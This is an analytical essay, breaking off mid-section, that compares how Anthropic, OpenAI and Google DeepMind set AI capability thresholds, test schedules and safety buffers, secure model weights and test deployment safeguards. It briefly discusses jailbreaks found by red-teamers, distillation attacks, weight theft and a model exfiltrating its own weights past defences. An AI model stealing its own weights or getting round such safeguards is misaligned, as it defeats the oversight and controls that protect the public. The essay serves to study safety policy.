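In October 2024 Anthropic stopped giving each model a single rating. In RSP 2024, Capability Thresholds describe what a model can do, and ASL Standards describe the safeguards it needs. Each threshold has its own required safeguards, which don't always make up a whole level. A model that reaches the CBRN threshold needs both the security and the deployment safeguards of ASL-3. A model that reaches only the AI research threshold needs at least ASL-3 security, and probably something stronger, but not necessarily the ASL-3 deployment safeguards. Anthropic explained that this let it apply safeguards to specific abilities rather than to broad classes of model. OpenAI had made a similar argument ten months earlier.

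The old replication trigger shows why Anthropic wanted the change. It would have required every ASL-3 safeguard, including those meant for weapons risks, for an ability that the company no longer considered especially dangerous. Anthropic replaced the trigger with a checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The company "aimed" to have ASL-3 security ready, or nearly ready, by then, so some of the old requirement remained as a target.

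Anthropic also uses the checkpoint for its new threshold for AI research. If a model can't do the software tasks, Anthropic assumes that it can't automate research either and doesn't test for that separately. A model meets the research threshold if it can either do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or cause "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defined as two years of ordinary progress in one year, measured by the effective compute of the world's most capable model.

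To turn that into a number, Anthropic used its estimate of 35-fold progress a year. Such growth multiplies from year to year, so two ordinary years correspond to

35 × 35 = 1,225

or roughly 1,000, as Anthropic rounded it. The rounding matters little, since one of the factors behind the 35 was only an informal estimate. A bigger difficulty is deciding what caused the acceleration. A company can also increase effective compute by buying far more chips, and Anthropic did not explain how it would separate that from the contribution of a model. Read literally, its numerical test could be met by a year of extraordinary spending.

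It is hard to say whether this threshold is higher than Google DeepMind's, even though both companies used numbers. Google DeepMind's example for level 1 is a model that triples the pace of algorithmic progress. On Anthropic's estimates, better algorithms multiply effective compute by 2.8 in an ordinary year. At triple the pace they would multiply it by 2.8 × 2.8 × 2.8, or about 22. If computing power still grew 4.2-fold and improvements after training still added a factor of 3, the year's total would be

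4.2 × 22 × 3 ≈ 277

which is well below 1,000. But "algorithmic progress" might also include the improvements made after training. In that case the ordinary yearly factor is 2.8 × 3 = 8.4, tripling the pace raises it to about 593, and the total comes to almost 2,500. FSF 1.0 doesn't define the term, so Google DeepMind's threshold could be either the lower or the higher of the two.

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium grades, explaining that they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This largely confirms that those grades had carried no consequences. It kept High and Critical but gave them general definitions that apply in every category. High now means that a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical means that it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

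OpenAI also removed some of the overlap between High and Critical. In the beta framework, both grades included helping an expert develop a new biological threat, differing only in how dangerous the threat was, and both included helping people with little or no training. Mowshowitz found the matching criteria almost impossible to tell apart. In the 2025 version, High covers models that help novices, while Critical covers models that can help experts develop highly dangerous new threats or carry out the whole process themselves. The drawback is that a model that helps an expert develop a new but less dangerous agent no longer counts as High for that reason.

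OpenAI's new thresholds for AI research are further apart. A model is High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up AI progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months. Anthropic's numerical test required only a doubling of the usual pace, so a model could meet it long before reaching OpenAI's Critical threshold.

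OpenAI also dropped the post-mitigation scores. It now grades only what a model can do, then judges separately whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It called its earlier method of repeating the same tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". The beta framework, for example, suggested lowering the score by restricting a model to trusted users, but that leaves the model unchanged, so repeating the test would give the same result.

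Each category now has its own list of required safeguards, as in RSP 2024. At the High level, AI self-improvement requires only stronger security, whereas biology also requires protection against misuse before outside release. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models.

That gap became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time the company had placed any model at that level. It reported that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The 2025 definition of Critical requires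 such attacks to work on "many" important systems, but the 2023 beta version required them to work on all software projects, so this finding alone would not have made Astra Critical in 2023.

Two days later OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections, as it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026). The beta framework might also have allowed the release, but only if Astra had scored Medium or lower with its safeguards in place. Under the 2025 rules, Astra kept its Critical rating on release, and the decision depended on whether OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough.

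## How often did models have to be tested, and how large was the safety margin?

A threshold is of little use if a company discovers only months later that its model has crossed it, but constant testing isn't practical. Anthropic pointed out in RSP 2023 that developers train models in discrete sizes and that examining a half-trained model takes effort. Each company therefore had to decide how much a model could improve before the next test. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a safety buffer, the gap between the level of ability that triggers a warning in testing and the level that would be dangerous.

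### The schedules

Under RSP 2023, Anthropic had to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even if a model reached that point partway through training. It also had to test every three months, because better fine-tuning and tools can make a finished model more capable without a new training run. It aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would reach the level of concern. Anthropic made this buffer larger than the fourfold testing interval so that training could continue while staff ran the tests. The buffer was more a target than a minimum, so if a model triggered a test much earlier than intended and wasn't close to being dangerous, staff were to write new tests. For higher safety levels, Anthropic thought it might have to test at every doubling of effective compute.

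OpenAI promised to test models "continually", meaning often enough to catch any non-trivial change in ability before, during and after training. This included testing whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. A summary by OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, likewise promised tests at every doubling of effective compute during training runs.

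This was the tightest schedule, but OpenAI stated no buffer and relied on its forecasts instead. In one of its worked examples, staff discover a much better way of prompting a model, recalculate, and find that a model still in training will probably reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months. This forecast triggers the rules on security and further development.

Google DeepMind was "aiming" to test at every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It wanted to be confident that a model would trigger the tests before coming within a 6x increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a Critical Capability Level.

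| | RSP 2023 | Preparedness Framework (beta) | FSF 1.0 | RSP 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in effective compute that requires a test | 4x | More than 2x | 6x | 4x |
| Other occasions | Every 3 months | Any non-trivial change in ability; major algorithmic breakthroughs | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6 months of accumulated improvements after training |
| Safety buffer | 6x | None stated | 6x, or 3 months of fine-tuning | None stated |

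### The worst case between two tests

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute. With a 6x buffer, the warning should come at 10 units. In the worst case, staff test the model at just under 10 units, it doesn't set off the warning, and training continues until the next required test. That test comes at just under 40 units on Anthropic's 4x schedule, well short of the danger point, but at just under 60 on Google DeepMind's 6x schedule, when the model is almost at the danger point.

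In general, if the interval is k and the buffer is b, a model that just misses a warning is next tested at k/b of the danger point. The scheme works only if this fraction is below 1:

Anthropic: 4/6 ≈ 0.67

Google DeepMind: 6/6 = 1

We can't apply the formula to OpenAI because b is missing. If OpenAI's tests detected a High model only once it was already High, b would be 1 and the fraction would be 2, so a model could reach twice the effective compute of the danger point before anyone noticed. OpenAI's frequent tests therefore gave less protection than they seem to, unless its forecasts were good.

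Improvements after training make the worst case worse. At the 3x a year that Anthropic informally estimated, they are worth a factor of about 1.3 every three months. If a model gains that much on top of a full interval's growth in compute, the comparison with the 6x buffer becomes:

Anthropic: 4 × 1.32 ≈ 5.3, against 6

Google DeepMind: 6 × 1.32 ≈ 7.9, against 6

Anthropic's testing schedule is still frequent enough, but only just, and Google DeepMind's isn't. Google DeepMind set 6x as the minimum warning it wanted from its tests, and it could have made them trigger earlier. But it wrote "6x in effective compute or 3 months of fine-tuning", and a buffer large enough for either one may not cover both at once.

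### From multiples to months

Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold progress a year makes it possible to turn the intervals into dates. If growth is steady, the number of months that a k-fold increase takes is

12 × ln(k) / ln(35)

This gives intervals of about 2.3 months for OpenAI's 2x, 4.7 months for Anthropic's 4x and 6 months for Google DeepMind's 6x. The 35-fold figure includes improvements made after training, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind covered with their three-month rules. Without those improvements, growth is about 12-fold a year and the intervals are roughly 3.4, 6.7 and 8.7 months.

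On either calculation, the three-month rule would require a test before the 4x or 6x rule did. At the 35-fold annual rate, total progress over three months is about 2.4x, so a company that tested every quarter would stay well within a 6x buffer.

The compute rules matter because progress at a single company comes in large training runs rather than steadily. In a 100-day run at constant speed that gives a new model 16 times the effective compute of its predecessor, the new model would match the old one's effective compute after about six days. Anthropic would have to test the new model on day 25, when it reached four times the old one's effective compute, and again at the end. OpenAI would test at around days 12, 25, 50 and 100. Google DeepMind would test on about day 37, and its compute rule wouldn't require another test during the run.

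Now suppose that the old model had only just missed the warning. The new one would then become dangerous at 6x, on about day 37. Anthropic's staff, starting on day 25, would have 12 days to finish their tests and act on them, but RSP 2024 says that testing and the decision that follows should ideally take about a month. Google DeepMind's staff would have no time, because their test would begin as the model reached the danger point.

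### What effective compute can miss

These calculations assume that each test is triggered at exactly the point its designers intended, that staff keep to the schedule, that dangerous abilities grow smoothly with effective compute, and that gains from training multiply with gains made afterwards. None of these assumptions is certain, and the one linking dangerous abilities to effective compute is especially doubtful.

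In 2023 Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through general measures of ability, such as cross-entropy loss on a test set, which measures how badly a model predicts the text on average. Virology and hacking make up a very small part of ordinary writing, so a model could improve a great deal at either while its average loss barely changed. This might happen if a developer trained a model heavily on computer code. In RSP 2024, Anthropic planned to partly address this by giving more weight to material relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science, though it warned that it might replace effective compute with another measure.

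Long tasks create a different problem. If an attack has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the attack about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it will succeed 12% of the time, and at 95%, 36%. Steady improvement on the individual steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in the ability to complete the attack, which could use up a buffer between two tests.

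A partly trained model is also hard to evaluate. It hasn't been through the later stages of fine-tuning, and Anthropic noted that performance may not rise in proportion to compute partway through a run. The company promised to do some fine-tuning before its mid-training tests, and considered making the tasks easier to allow for what the model still lacked.

### Getting a model to do its best

A buffer also shrinks if testers fail to bring out everything a model can do. Anthropic's margin on the compute schedule was a factor of 6/4, or 1.5. Poor elicitation would exceed that margin if it made a model look more than 1.5 times weaker in effective compute than it was. Anthropic informally estimated that techniques applied after training improve models by that much in about four and a half months. A testing team half a year behind the best available methods could therefore miss a dangerous model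 even if it kept to the schedule.

In 2023, Anthropic gave detailed instructions for its autonomy tests. Staff had to use something close to the best elicitation methods they knew. They were to train the model in general computer use, on tasks similar but not identical to those in the test, and make it as helpful as possible so that it wouldn't refuse. During a test, nobody could explain the task to the model or clear up a misunderstanding. Each attempt had a budget of roughly $1,000, about the cost of employing a human expert for eight hours. Afterwards, a person had to read the record and work out why the model had failed, in case the test was at fault. For instance, a model that kept giving up early might only need different software around it.

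OpenAI's standard was the "worst known case" for each kind of misuse. It would test fine-tuned versions of a model as well as the base model, which would be given prompts written for the purpose. It set no budget and gave no detailed procedure. Google DeepMind listed elicitation under future work and said it was equipping its testers with the best techniques. This is a large gap in FSF 1.0, because a 6x buffer means little without some idea of how much ability the tests will miss.

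In RSP 2024, Anthropic replaced its detailed instructions with a requirement that testers show they couldn't get dangerous results even with as much effort as a realistic attacker would make. Testers had to assume that an attacker might steal the weights or get around the safeguards, so they had to test versions without safety training. At a minimum, they would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. This standard describes the danger better, since attackers don't work to a fixed budget, but it is harder to check because people can disagree about how much effort is realistic.

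### The rule for passing

Among the first frameworks, only RSP 2023 has a complete pass rule, and it applies only to the autonomy tasks. A model sets off the warning if it succeeds at least once in ten tries on at least half of those tasks. Anthropic set the success rate this low because it thought a model that could do something 10% of the time could probably be improved to do it far more often.

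The rule is fairly sensitive. Suppose that a model has the same chance of success on every try at every task. If that chance is 10%, the probability of at least one success in ten tries is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A model sets off the warning if it passes three of the five sample tasks. A model with exactly the ability that concerned Anthropic has about a 77% chance of doing this, so the test would miss it nearly one time in four. A model with a 20% chance of passing a task on each try would almost certainly set off the warning, and one with a 5% chance would do so about a third of the time. More tries would have reduced the risk of a miss and been affordable, since ten tries at each of five tasks cost at most about $50,000.

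The relationship between the rule and the buffer is much less clear. Anthropic wrote that it had chosen the 50% mark to create the buffer, but it gave no evidence that a model at that mark was a factor of six away from danger, rather than two or twenty. RSP 2023 also uses the 50% mark to define an ASL-3 model. If that definition is read literally, the warning level and the danger level were the same, so there was no buffer.

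This confusion led to a dispute over Anthropic's May 2024 evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus, which called the pass rule a "yellow line". Anthropic's staff used "yellow line" for a score above which they could no longer rule out a dangerous ability, and "red line" for the ability itself. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, complained that Anthropic had turned a threshold into a mere warning without amending its policy. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's staff replied that the difference was only in terminology.

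Another commenter found that the policy called the five tasks examples and placeholders. On this reading, the threshold applied to tasks of that general kind, and Anthropic hadn't formally changed it. The commenter still thought that Anthropic had either chosen a poor warning test or come to regard the five tasks as unusually easy without saying so. Stein-Perlman apologised and withdrew the charge. The withdrawal seems right, but Anthropic had caused the misunderstanding by using one number for two purposes.

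### Anthropic's account of its first year

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed RSP 2023. Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of the policy's full requirements in four ways:

- It finished its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month limit.
- It replaced the sample autonomy tasks with others, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first.
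- Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. Another was best-of-N, which takes several answers from a model and keeps the best.
- In one field, which it didn't name, it hadn't designed the tests to establish the 6x buffer.

Anthropic concluded that all four had posed minimal risk. The delay was trivial, and staff had used the extra days to improve the tests. The company also believed its new autonomy tasks were a better measure than the old ones.

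The missing techniques are more worrying, because they were already standard and took little effort to use. Anthropic wrote that the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" was low. The Anthropic staff member who commented on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* said that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were too far from the thresholds for it to matter. This argument is stronger, but it depends on the 2024 models being weak. The same mistake could be serious with a model near a threshold.

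Anthropic's most important admission was the missing buffer. Its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence, so staff had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic thought this acceptable while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions later. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) publicly summarised the late tests, the changed tasks and the missing techniques, but only the longer account it linked to mentioned the buffer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind hadn't published a comparable review of their own frameworks, so Anthropic's admissions shouldn't be taken as evidence that it did worse.

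### Six months and no fixed buffer

RSP 2024 kept the 4x interval but doubled the time limit to six months. Staff first had to check quickly whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had tested thoroughly. A model met that standard if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold, as measured by automated tests in the relevant fields, or if six months' worth of post-training improvements had accumulated. Anthropic measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure. The officer in charge of the policy could also order a full assessment at any time.

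The company's reason for the change was that testing every three months had left its teams too little time to make the tests more thorough or improve their methods. The three-day delay, which led to better tests, supports this. But the longer interval has a cost. Six months of improvements at 3x a year are worth a factor of about 1.7, so the worst case becomes

4 × 1.73 ≈ 6.9

which is more than the old buffer of 6. Anthropic would have had to make its tests go off earlier to keep the margin it had promised in 2023.

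RSP 2024 dropped the 6x figure on the grounds that the science of testing was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. The positive case it requires must hold unless there are surprising advances in widely available techniques, and staff must allow for someone stealing the model and improving it in the following months. They also informally forecast how the model will score by the next round of tests. If a model is just below a threshold, the officer in charge can limit further training to less than the usual 4x.

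In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman objected that the company had promised only to make its quick checks "routinely", and said that a firm promise of a full assessment at least every six months would be better. The Anthropic staff member thought the policy already said this. Another commenter noticed that the old rule seemed to require staff to finish tests within three months of the last round, whereas the new rule determines when they start. If testing takes a month, seven months could pass between sets of results, enough time for an eightfold improvement at 35-fold progress a year. Stein-Perlman accepted that Anthropic intended to test at least every six months, and was mainly annoyed that the wording made the commitment hard to state.

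A critic at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, thought the new approach would let Anthropic move the goalposts as its models improved. The change to the buffer partly supports this criticism. Once Anthropic removed the number, outsiders could no longer compare the testing interval with the safety margin. But Anthropic had never shown that it could measure a 6x buffer, and in at least one field it hadn't designed its tests to do so.

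### How the companies time their tests now

Google DeepMind has also given up its fixed intervals. Under version 3.1, it assesses each new frontier model before the first external deployment, but can make exceptions for low-risk releases, such as giving a few trusted testers access. For later versions, staff look at the model's general test scores, size and other features after a round of post-training. They repeat the full assessment if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier case that its risks were acceptable. The company still designs its "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next assessment, and it may test more often if progress speeds up. However, it no longer says how large the buffer is.

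This is a sensible way to avoid pointless tests, but it ties the main assessment to release. A model that staff use internally for months could improve a good deal before the rule requires a full assessment. Google DeepMind says it manages risks throughout development, but it gives no timetable.

OpenAI's 2025 framework relies heavily on "scalable evaluations", automated tests that staff can repeat quickly as new versions appear. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also describes checks that these tests measure the right things. OpenAI presents the results in Capabilities Reports, which replaced the Scorecard and assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

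Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required a Risk Report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The reports cover all the company's public models, and internal models if Anthropic decides that they pose significant extra risks. Anthropic also provides updates on individual models between reports, and it revised the rules for these updates in May 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the new policy from inside the company, argued that some of the old requirements had been distorting Anthropic's safety work.

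Interpreting the results is now harder than testing on time. Claude Opus 4.6 and other recent models pass most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the tests can't measure how much further the models' abilities go. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reported that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to decide whether Opus 4.6 could replace its entry-level researchers.

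## How well did the weights of a dangerous model have to be protected from theft?

A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A thief who copies the weights escapes these controls and can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. Google DeepMind gave this as its reason for including security in FSF 1.0.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, set out how much a thief saves by stealing a model instead of training one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to work that out from the weights. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably two, that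 had already leaked permanently.

### RAND's security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, then defined a security level (SL) for stopping each group. The levels are cumulative, and the table gives only a few of the measures RAND suggested for each.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; logs of who opens sensitive files |
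| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
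| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees, and estimated which groups of attackers could use each. Eight were probably feasible only for the attackers at SL4 and SL5.

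The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. It also warned that its lists of measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that says it follows SL3 may therefore be aiming to stop the same attackers without having taken every measure on RAND's list.

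### What Anthropic and OpenAI required in 2023

Anthropic based the security rules in RSP 2023 on a draft of RAND's work. ASL-2 required protection only against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 required that non-state attackers be "unlikely" to be able to steal the weights, and that states be unable to do so without significant expense. The requirement for non-state attackers excluded about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state. The ASL-3 standard is close to RAND's SL3, with some extra protection against states. If tests gave a warning during training, Anthropic had to meet this standard before continuing.

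Anthropic also planned to store sensitive weights centrally, let staff work with them through controlled interfaces instead of downloading them, and require more than one person to approve certain actions. It would search its premises for intruders and set up decoy systems to catch attackers. It also planned to restrict knowledge of its training methods, because somebody who learned them could build a dangerous model without stealing one.

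The word "unlikely" leaves some room for argument. Suppose that each serious attempt at theft has a 2% chance of success and that Anthropic faces 50 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Any one attacker is unlikely to steal the weights, but at least one of them probably will. Anthropic didn't specify whether its security standard applied to a single attempt or to all attempts combined.

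OpenAI clearly stated that a High pre-mitigation score in any category would trigger stronger security, but it defined that security only as network and computing controls designed to help prevent theft, "as assessed and implemented by the Security team". It said these measures "might" require limiting access to a named list of people, running the model only in restricted environments, and giving security work higher priority.

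Leaving the details to specialists makes some sense because different models attract different thieves, but the same team would decide what protection was needed, build it and judge whether it was good enough. The framework also set no separate security standard for Critical models, although they would attract much stronger attackers.

OpenAI's security also affected one of its risk scores, because the Critical grade for autonomy depended partly on whether a model could get its own weights past existing defences. Better security could therefore keep a model below Critical even if its abilities stayed the same. This is a reasonable way to measure risk, but nobody outside OpenAI could check the score without knowing how good its defences were.

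### Google DeepMind's levels had no triggers

Google DeepMind described its security measures in more detail than OpenAI did. FSF 1.0 has five levels, and the company matched four of them to an interim version of RAND's scale:

- **Level 0** is ordinary industry practice, such as multifactor authentication, and has no RAND equivalent.
- **Level 1** limits access to the most valuable models and separates models in development from those in use (roughly RAND's level 3).
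- **Level 2** stops individuals outside the core research team from opening the weights on their own, unless they have a business need (levels 3 to 4).
- **Level 3** requires developers with such access to use tamper-resistant workstations that keep detailed logs (level 4).
- **Level 4** puts the weights out of reach of nearly all staff, even when several of them act together, and relies on specialised hardware (level 5).

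But Google DeepMind didn't assign any of these security levels to a Critical Capability Level. It promised only "appropriate" security, so a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon could have received level 1 or level 4 security without violating the framework. Google DeepMind's second deployment level included security level 2, but it hadn't assigned the deployment levels to Critical Capability Levels either.

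Google DeepMind (2025) filled the gap in version 2.0, published in February 2025, by recommending a RAND level for each misuse threshold. Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps this approach with somewhat different thresholds.

| Ability | FSF 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons | Unassigned (biology only) | SL2 | Level 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Unassigned | SL2 | Level 2+ |
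| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | Not covered | Level 2+ |
| Speeding up AI research | Unassigned | SL3 | Level 3 |
| Automating AI research | Unassigned | SL4 | Level 4 |

FSF 2.0 recommended RAND's security level 2 (SL2) for weapons and cyberattacks, which was surprisingly low. In FSF 1.0, even the first step above ordinary practice was roughly equivalent to SL3. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

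Google DeepMind argued that the people who would gain most from help with CBRN weapons have few resources and probably couldn't steal a model. This overlooks that a capable criminal group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and an amateur would then only have to download a file. The company argued more convincingly that the net harm from a theft is less certain for cyberattacks, because defenders may also benefit from more capable models, and that strict security slows down research.

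These levels were recommendations for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind said that its own security might often exceed them. It also thought they would do little good unless every frontier developer adopted them. The recommended level for a model could change, for example, if the model was no more capable than widely available ones that hadn't contributed to severe harm, or if the benefits of publishing its weights outweighed the risks.

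### Which attackers did RSP 2024 cover?

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its list of security measures with a more general standard and a more detailed list of attackers. ASL-3 security had to make the company "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights by:

- hacktivists
- criminal hacker groups
- organised cybercrime groups
- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
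- Anthropic's own employees
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques

Anthropic put these attackers out of scope:

- state-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with new kinds of attack or through a compromised insider
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop new attacks using zero-days, meaning software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about

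In a footnote, it also excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Anthropic justified these exclusions by saying that further tests should confirm that the model wouldn't make such attackers much more dangerous. That is plausible for a state that already has a weapons programme, but the state might also lose control of the weights or pass them on. Anthropic said the change clarified which attackers it meant, but it also weakened the requirement. RSP 2023 had required that theft involve significant expense even for states, while RSP 2024 dropped this requirement for states that targeted Anthropic. Only the stronger security that Anthropic expected to need for its AI research threshold was meant to stop such states.

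Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require about 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. It also planned for independent experts to check its assessment of the threats, test a sample of its controls and try to break in. These experts had to be well known in the industry and to have done well in hacking competitions.

Anthropic also removed its ASL-2 commitment, made in RSP 2023, to monitor for large-scale attempts to extract details of a model through its answers. In a distillation attack, for instance, someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. This can copy much of the first model's ability without access to its weights. Anthropic dropped the commitment because its ASL-2 models hadn't reached a dangerous threshold, though it still considered distillation a concern for more capable models.

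### Which standard could an outsider have checked?

No outsider could have used public information alone to check whether a company met any of these standards. A lack of known thefts proves little, because the best attackers often stay hidden for years. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

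An auditor with access to the company would have found FSF 1.0 the easiest framework to check, because it's fairly clear whether a researcher outside the core team can open the weights alone. But Google DeepMind hadn't said which models needed that protection, so the auditor couldn't have found the company in breach.

RSP 2024 was the most useful standard for holding a company to account. An auditor could hire people with the skills of a cybercrime group, have them attack the system, and compare the result with Anthropic's list. The staffing figure is also easy to check, although "security-adjacent" could cover many jobs and Anthropic only expected to reach the figure. RSP 2023 gave more specific measures but described the attackers more vaguely.

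OpenAI's beta framework was the hardest to check, because its standard was whatever the Security team judged sufficient. OpenAI promised independent audits of its scorecard tests and the "corresponding mitigations", which might have included security, but the audits' stated purpose was to ensure that OpenAI reported results accurately.

Outsiders still have to guess how secure the companies are. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker gave a personal estimate because the information wasn't public. The speaker also said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. A company that did this would fall short of RAND's suggestions for SL2.

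### ASL-3 in practice and the current rules

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4 and announced them on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had begun preparing before any model required them because it expected that one soon might.

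One of the new measures takes advantage of the size of the weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that staff have time to notice and block a theft. If a model's weights took up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but would need more than 18 days at a hundredth of that speed.

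Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become tight enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken into much of its network. RAND's experts had disagreed sharply about this method. Some considered it extremely useful, while others thought it would hinder legitimate work without stopping thieves.

Anthropic had also changed its policy on 14 May, eight days before the announcement, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The update excluded more insiders from the scope of ASL-3 security by removing employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. These employees have the best opportunity to steal the weights, and reducing the risk from insiders is one of the main purposes of RAND's SL3. The change made ASL-3 weaker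 than SL3 in an important respect just before Anthropic first had to meet the ASL-3 standard.

In version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic separated the safeguards it plans to maintain on its own from stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. Google DeepMind had taken a similar position on its security levels a year earlier.

Google DeepMind has since moved closer to Anthropic's original standard. Level 2+, introduced in version 3.1, starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. These may include background checks, an insider-threat team and round-the-clock attack response. The company now also guards against people tampering with the weights and against a model stealing its own weights. However, as with its releases, it may accept weaker security than it recommends if it protects its models as well as rivals protect theirs with similar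 abilities.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the security controls for High models more fully than the beta version did, under headings such as defence in depth, access management and auditing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a section on security risks.

Protecting the weights doesn't protect the knowledge of how to make them. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the five-level approach to research ideas and training methods, which a thief may be able to learn from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Limits on outgoing data can't prevent that kind of theft. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had both mentioned restricting access to such knowledge, but all three companies built their security standards mainly around the weights.

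## What safeguards did a dangerous model need before people could use it?

Good security protects a model from theft, but most people who want to misuse a model will open an account. All three companies planned similar defences against these users, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers and watching for misuse. They disagreed about how to show that these defences were good enough.

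### How each company would test its safeguards

Anthropic relied mainly on red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Under RSP 2023, Anthropic could not release an ASL-3 model until it had passed a test in which world-class experts, working with prompt engineers, tried to get dangerous help from it. They had to test the finished product, with its refusals and misuse detection switched on. Anthropic expected this to take at least "many dozens of hours" per topic and wanted specialists in each threat, not students or generalists. The model passed if the information the experts got wasn't accurate, detailed and frequent enough to significantly help someone cause a catastrophe.

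Even a thorough red team has far less time than the public. Suppose that it takes an expert 1,000 hours on average to find a certain jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), and that every hour of work has the same chance of success. The chance that a team finds it in 100 hours is

1 − e^(−100/1,000) ≈ 0.10

If users then spend a total of 10,000 equally skilled hours on the problem, somebody will almost certainly find it.

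RSP 2023 therefore added measures for the period after release. Software would look for attempts at catastrophic misuse, and in the worst cases Anthropic would work with the police or national security authorities. Anthropic or its customers would keep a model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. When Anthropic learned of a dangerous jailbreak, it would fix it promptly, for example within half the time an attacker would realistically need to cause a catastrophe. If the attacker needed at least 60 days, Anthropic would have 30.

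These measures have gaps. The time limit starts when Anthropic learns of the jailbreak, which may be long after an attacker found it, and a fix can't take back answers the model has already given. Thirty days of records is also short compared with the year Anthropic later allowed for a weapons project.

OpenAI planned to repeat its capability tests after adding safeguards to a model, and could release the model only if every category then scored Medium or lower. The scores before and after are on the same scale, so a reader can see how much the safeguards are supposed to achieve.

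Google DeepMind set out four levels of deployment safeguards in FSF 1.0:

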